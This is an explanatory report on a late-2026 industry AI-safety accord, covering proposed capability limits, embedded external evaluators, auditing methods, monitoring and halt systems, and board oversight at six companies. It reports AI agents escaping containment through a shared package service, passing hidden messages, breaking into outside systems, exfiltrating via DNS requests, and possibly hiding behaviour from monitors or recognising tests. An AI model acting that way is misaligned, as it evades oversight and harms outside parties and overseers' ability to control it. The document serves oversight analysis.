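In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits for their models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a particular milestone. Altman presented this as a way to carry out the accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop shared standards, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The proposal would add thresholds of this kind to the accord, which has none.

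On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made the wider case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that because people should stay in control of their future, a value Altman had also defended on the podcast, companies should keep building AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. This is consistent with what he told Politico, because there he opposed limits on who may use AI, while the essay is about how powerful the models may get. A limit on capability could even help keep risks bounded if it stops development before models become too capable for people to monitor.

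Their limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. However, the essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what happens to a company that breaks the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

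In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education technologist Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far as a criticism of the idea, since a movable limit can still stop a company that cannot show its safeguards work. But it is close to the truth about the essay, because nobody has yet set a limit for a company to break.

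### Perplexity, and Kaplan's reply

The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next word or piece of a word in huge amounts of text. Testers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each piece that came next. They average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. At one in four, its perplexity would be 4.

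Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores going back to GPT-3.5, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed this and called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also found it useful but said that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because each company divides text into pieces in its own way and trains on different data. He also said that perplexity covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, despite almost three years of progress between them.

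Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The main drawback is that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

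Companies could also game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen limit could increase the risk of the catastrophe Altman wants to rule out.

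Kaplan therefore wants companies to track, in addition to loss, a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed a way to track AI's share of that research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly relevant to Altman's distinction between bounded and catastrophic risk. If a model can hide what it is doing, its makers cannot rely on its recorded behaviour to judge how much harm it could do.

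## The external auditor's access, independence and right to publish

A company can check whether its own models are hiding something, but outsiders have little reason to trust what it reports. The accord's third layer, an external auditor or evaluator, could give outsiders a reason to trust the findings, depending on what the company shows the auditor and what the auditor may publish. The accord sets no terms for either, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since written their own.

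### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside checks on frontier AI have been tests of models, which reveal little about the companies that built them. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they examined how well the model could plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, among other things.

The accord calls for an audit of controls, whether the company hires an auditor or an evaluator. In such an audit, the auditor starts with the company, checking whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs, who reads the alerts overnight, and what the staff did after the last alert. A company with a dangerous model could pass if its controls are good, and a careless company should fail even if its model is harmless.

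On the day of the signing, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their makers, argued that external evaluators should work inside the companies. The main example in its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is the Hugging Face break-in, which a test of the finished model could not have caught because it happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo does this sort of work itself, so it gains if companies agree, but its example is still a good one.

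### The steps of an audit

The company and the auditor first agree on what to check. A claim such as "our model is safe" is too vague to test. OpenAI published two helpful definitions a week before the accord, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and the company should state which risks, conditions and assumptions the claim covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity, and states what risk remains.

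To test a claim about training, an auditor may need the training data, the logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The auditor also needs time with staff, because they know how a procedure works in practice, which the documents may not show. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

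Next, the auditor tries to prove the claim wrong. Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch agents that break the rules. The auditor could plant 100 records of rule-breaking among ordinary ones and count how many the monitors flag. If they flag 93, the auditor has a detection rate of 93% and seven misses to study. If they flag all *n* planted records, the auditor can be 95% confident only that their true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 records. Showing that they miss fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 records, and the result would hold only for the kinds of rule-breaking that the auditor thought to plant.

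OpenAI's September document goes beyond monitors by asking assessors to check whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. The check on training matters because a monitor might catch an agent like Anthropic's reckless ones, but a company that never looks at what it rewarded will probably train another.

The auditor's report should cover the conclusion, the evidence for it and whatever the auditor could not check. A May review by METR (2026) shows how much a simple pass or fail would leave out. In a February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a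 staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion largely for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

Following up means checking that the company fixed what the auditor found. Anthropic planned to revise its February report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one. METR recommended that people read the original, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see what had been wrong. OpenAI's September principles would give companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. That delay is sensible for a security hole that a criminal could use, but less attractive for a badly argued safety case, because the public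 might see only the repaired version.

Two audits with the same conclusion can also deserve very different amounts of trust. Accountants distinguish the "reasonable assurance" of a full audit from the "limited assurance" of a lighter review. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four assurance levels for frontier AI, ranging from audits over a fixed period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The accord mentions no levels, so a signatory could satisfy it with the lightest review available.

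### What accountants have and AI auditors lack

The accord's layers closely resemble the system for checking the accounts of US public companies, which took its present form with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It is not publicly known whether Zuckerberg, Huang or the White House had the Act in mind. Congress passed it after accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Enron already had internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of its board, and all of them failed. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

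Congress kept the layers but changed the incentives. Under the Act, an audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company whose accounts it audits, and the partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. If one of the firm's auditors leaves to become the client's finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. The board's audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so managers cannot fire an auditor for asking difficult questions.

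The Act also created a supervisor for the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects audit firms' files and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls, which is the closest parallel to what the accord calls for.

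The accord includes no equivalent of these rules. A signatory's auditor could also sell the company consulting services, hope for a job there, and report to the manager whose work is under review, as long as the board committee also received the report. Nobody inspects AI auditors, either. If an auditor spent a week at a company and missed something obvious, the public would probably find out only after an accident.

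Copying the Act in full would not work yet, because accountants check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and frontier AI has no such rules. For this reason, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. She wrote that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

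If Cotra is right, AI auditors need to publish more than accountants do. Investors can rely on an accountant's short opinion without seeing the working papers, because they know which rules the accountant applied. An AI auditor's opinion is mostly judgement, and other researchers can test that judgement only if they see the evidence.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic was the first signatory to announce a new arrangement, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both the accord's auditor clause and a promise Amodei made in September, before the accord existed. He had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. So Anthropic presents the arrangement as meeting both commitments, and would probably have made it without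 the accord.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that the two agreed on beforehand, but Anthropic alone decides what falls into them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, both with less access and narrower rights to publish.

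Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. In the past it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used their models for free.

The first results, on 5 November, came from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about this.

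METR also contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

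Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its estimate, since 1.97 is just under two. But a reader of "not yet" would naturally imagine a larger gap. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out, and METR was free to do so.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

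After a committee of British MPs asked to see more, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September, after Amodei's pledge, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators similar access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

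| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Training runs and alignment | The models' internal workings | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
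| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's practice, monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce publishes nothing on internal-only models |

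OpenAI presents these pilots as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that plausible. He welcomes the choice of assessors but does not think the pilots meet Altman's promise. Transluce called the pilot a first step and agreed with him about its own access, writing that it is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI turned down, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete,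 unredacted findings, as the accord calls for.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms, because outsiders have no other way to study those models. An unreleased experimental model took part in the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July. If Transluce found signs of trouble in a model like that, it could tell the committee, but the public would not find out unless OpenAI chose to disclose them.

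Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo plans two reports, which will also cover the questions it could not assess. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

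Critics found the access to staff too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably make an engineer with a complaint about a manager hesitate to contact them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

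Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make training safer. This could be very useful, but it is more like the accord's second layer, the internal review team, than an outside audit. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. An accounting firm in that position would have had to consider carefully whether it could still audit the would-be buyer. OpenAI's protocols do at least cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

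### The other four signatories

Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia do not appear to have announced embedded assessors by early December. But Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had earlier given METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR used it to assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, and reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

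That was more than six months before the accord. Google and Meta therefore can't easily argue that such access is impractical or too dangerous. SpaceX and Nvidia were not part of the pilot.

### Who picks the examiner

The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin and the computer scientist Toby Walsh have objected that the accord lets companies choose their own examiners. An examiner who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient one from the start. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends.

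Public companies also choose and pay their auditors, even under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Their investors are protected because a lax auditor risks a lawsuit or a ban, and because directors rather than managers choose the auditor. So the objection is right about the accord, but choice is only part of the problem. A signatory could reduce the problem now by having its board committee appoint the auditor for a fixed term that managers cannot cut short.

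*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a more personal version of the complaint two weeks before the signing. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would have one by the same standard. He also considers METR too small for the job. His most serious point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

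METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November and its blunt review in May are evidence against the suspicion that friendship makes it lenient, but they don't address the point about authority. Anthropic tolerated criticism of a survey and a disputed threshold. It is much harder to predict how the company would react, a few months before or after selling shares to the public, to a finding that it should stop training its best model.

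Defenders of the current arrangements can reply that hardly anyone else could do the work. The people who know how to tell whether a model is faking good behaviour mostly trained, worked or studied alongside the people who build such models. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that access is not enough if reviewers lack the right expertise or use methods that nobody can compare. Independence rules as strict as those for accountants might exclude almost everyone with the necessary expertise. But this shortage is no reason for the company under examination, rather than a government body or an industry regulator, to choose the auditor.

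Confidentiality is a better defence, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target. METR has had two security incidents this year (METR, 2026). In March attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It therefore makes sense to keep the most valuable material on the company's own premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

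Secrecy makes less sense as a reason to refuse everybody else. Anthropic could have offered Byrne's committee a supervised reading of the redacted evidence, or let a second evaluator check METR's reasoning against it. Governments use both methods for secrets of comparable value. Anthropic currently decides what to withhold, even though it benefits from withholding it, and the only outsiders who know whether it decided fairly have agreed not to give the details.

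The right to publish does the most to make up for the auditor's weak position. An evaluator that cannot fine or stop a company can still embarrass it, and a company is less likely to refuse a request if the evaluator can report the refusal. The right is most effective when the evaluator may publish unfavorable conclusions about any model, including unreleased ones. METR has come close to that at Anthropic, while Transluce's terms at OpenAI rule it out. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to keep them independent.

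## Internal controls, review teams and board committees at the six companies

An outside assessor can only examine controls that a company has built, and the accord leaves building them to the companies. Most had begun this work long before September 2026. On the day of the signing, Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies already took some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that California law also requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control over a model. A signatory could therefore have documented many of its internal controls before the accord.

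| Company | Internal controls before signing | Separate internal review | Board committee | Change since signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; tighter isolation and monitoring from July 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Four embedded assessors; new containment and a central halt system, described in November |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy; risk reports | Risk assessment teams | Unclear, but a trust elects most directors | METR staff on site; a new trustee |
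| Google | Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Safety councils at Google DeepMind | Audit and compliance committee, with a general remit | No embedded assessor announced by early December; otherwise unclear |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | In-house experts advise senior leaders | Audit and risk oversight committee, with a general remit | As for Google |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Risk Management Framework (2025) | Staff named as "risk owners" | Unclear | As for Google |
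| Nvidia | Risk assessment for its own models (2025) | Unclear | Audit committee, with a general remit | As for Google |

Under most of these frameworks, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, and if the model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards before going further. Some thresholds are much stricter than others. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed the release of a model that gave dishonest answers almost half the time on a test called MASK. The auditors' role under the accord does not include questioning a threshold like that.

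### OpenAI's summer of pauses

OpenAI's controls are the best documented of the six companies', mainly because they failed in public. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and in May 2026 it added a governance framework to meet Californian and European law. The new framework applied to released models, but it covered internal models only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight, and the worst trouble that summer came from internal models.

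OpenAI trained a model to work on long tasks, and staff who tried it saw failures that the usual tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and began monitoring the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart from each other and off the internet, but in the Hugging Face break-in they got around both restrictions through one shared service, Artifactory, which supplies software packages internally. The agents left each other messages there and used it to reach the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Artifactory became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

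OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Staff used the time to harden the research environments and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

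Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs of data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

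That last rule is good because it makes staff justify continuing rather than stopping. It also costs money. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Anthropic was still disclosing break-ins by its own models until 9 September, so its safeguards were probably weaker than it thought.

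That same day, Lehane (2026) listed two further controls for Astra in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI now monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and the model had to pass an alignment test before more staff could use it. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, also conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risk, which the accord did not change three weeks later.

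### Safety cases

On 28 September, the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published guidelines for its training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the developer should have a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are under control.

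Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to show why a disaster is unlikely, and inspectors can then challenge their argument.

To show that a training run will not lead a model to damage anyone else's computers, a company might argue that the model cannot reach the internet and that, if it did, monitoring would detect this in time for staff to stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Attack exercises could test the barrier between the model and the internet, planted examples of bad behaviour could test the monitoring, and drills could show how fast staff respond.

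In a hypothetical case, the barrier fails in one run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1/100 × 1/20, or one in 2,000. But a model capable enough to get out may also be good at appearing harmless to the monitors. If they miss half of all escapes, the chance rises to one in 200. Artifactory is a real example of a part that more than one barrier depended on, and reviewers of a safety case should look for such shared parts first.

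OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. Even in older industries, a safety case can become a formality. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the safety case's writers had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

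### Two and a half hours, then 35 seconds

OpenAI published those guidelines during its second pause. On 20 September an agent in training had found a flaw in how its environment handled DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses. It used DNS requests to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports.

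The monitoring worked, but the response was slow. Under the August rule, staff should pause after 30 minutes if they cannot rule out a breach of a critical boundary. If this alert had the highest priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

The company has since described a much faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across its research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The delay occurs because the machines store each permission to run for a short time before checking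 it again, and OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop. If most of the two and a half hours in September was spent deciding, a faster switch would have saved little time. The system now stops a training job automatically when the monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, which better addresses a delay in deciding.

A large group of agents can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If each agent produced 50 pieces of text a second, a made-up speed for illustration, together they would produce 17.5 million pieces in the 35 seconds before they stopped.

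### Three stages, with a review between them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
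| Internal deployment | The internet, staff Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and infrastructure | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External deployment | Tasks from people and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

In the research stage, OpenAI puts three barriers around each model: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the group of computers. OpenAI keeps testing the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

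The step from research to internal use looks the most dangerous, because OpenAI starts to rely more on alignment just as the model gains access to the company's own code. OpenAI writes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so the review has to justify relying on it more during internal use. Part of the evidence comes from replaying records of real programming work to see how the new model would behave. These replays are harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented puzzle is. OpenAI also continues to monitor everything the model does.

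OpenAI's closest match to the accord's internal review team is its Safety Advisory Group. The group "may" examine decisions at each stage, which is weaker than the accord's wording that gives the review team the job of making sure that controls work. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident to the public, and the group makes the decision when people disagree.

OpenAI's board committee has more power than the accord calls for. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and the committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on terms that allowed the committee to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds permitted it.

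The committee already had the power to stop a release during the summer, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face and approaching federal websites. That power does little about a model that escapes before anyone proposes to release it. To prevent another such incident, a committee would also have to oversee training and hear about alerts within hours.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, which calls for stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Changes to the policy need approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also elects most of the directors.

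Anthropic says the trust has five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold no shares in the company for their own benefit and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July. The trust itself holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove certain directors.

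*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats. Common shareholders elect two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, investors with preferred shares elect one, and the trust elects the other four. This is an advantage for an independent committee. If its members were chosen from the trust's four directors, they would owe their positions to people who gain nothing when Claude sells well, and Dario Amodei could not dismiss them for delaying a launch.

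However, trust-appointed directors were not in the majority when Anthropic signed the accord. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that they were. But another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. As chief executive, Amodei has the deciding vote in a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so he could have settled an even split over whether to release a model.

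Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, promises the trust a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That count includes empty seats, so the trust may lack a majority of the sitting directors while its own seats are vacant. The trust can fix this by filling its seats promptly, but the accord doesn't require it to.

Under the filing, the seven founders will also hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This will make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, but their audit committees must still be independent. Nasdaq would not require an AI safety committee to be independent unless Anthropic made its audit committee responsible for AI safety.

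Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its recent appointments partly support that second view. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs joined after Bernanke, an economist. The directors the trust has elected include Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

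Such people can be independent but unable to judge whether a training method rewards deception. But company directors often rely on specialists, and they don't need expertise in machine learning to ask why managers want to launch before a fix is ready. Their lack of expertise would matter most if Anthropic's researchers and an outside assessor disagreed about the evidence, as Anthropic and METR did over a warning threshold.

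### A chipmaker and a founder's company

The accord fits Nvidia awkwardly because its controls apply to models, while Nvidia earns most of its money from chips. Selling chips raises other safety questions, such as who buys them and what the buyers train with them. Nvidia doesn't have to answer these questions under the accord, which calls for each company to check only its own technology and treats that technology as models.

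Nvidia trains a family of models called Nemotron and lets anyone download them. It can test the models before release, but afterwards they run on other people's computers, where Nvidia cannot monitor them or stop them within 35 seconds. This makes the accord's call for monitoring during deployment nearly impossible to meet. A careful company would put more weight on testing before release, since it cannot take back a downloaded model. Meta faces the same difficulty with the models it has released for download.

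Nvidia's board suits the accord well. Jensen Huang owns less than 5% of the company and each share carries one vote, so shareholders can elect directors he does not want. SpaceX's xAI division builds frontier models, which gives a safety committee plenty to oversee, but other shareholders have little power to elect directors Elon Musk opposes because he has long held well over half of the votes.

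Tests of a director's independence usually cover whether the director works for the company or does business with it. A director of SpaceX could pass such a test and still need Musk's support to stay on the board. That dependence is a serious problem for a committee meant mainly to overrule the person in charge. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that directors of Tesla, Musk's car company, had not been independent of him when they approved his pay. The state's supreme court restored the pay in 2025.

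Mark Zuckerberg also has such power at Meta, where he controls a majority of the votes, as Google's founders do at its parent company. A committee can still be useful under a controlling owner because it creates a record that he was warned, making it harder for him to deny this later. SpaceX could also promise that Musk will not remove a committee member during a fixed term, though the accord does not require this.

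### What the accord changed and what the incidents changed

The claim that the accord mostly restates existing practice is largely right for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had controls and internal reviewers and had used outside testers, and OpenAI also had a board committee. For them, the accord mainly added a duty to have both the internal reviewers and an outside assessor report to directors. The claim is harder to defend for the other four companies. They had frameworks, but an audit committee with a general remit is quite different from a committee that reads reports on whether a model's safeguards work.

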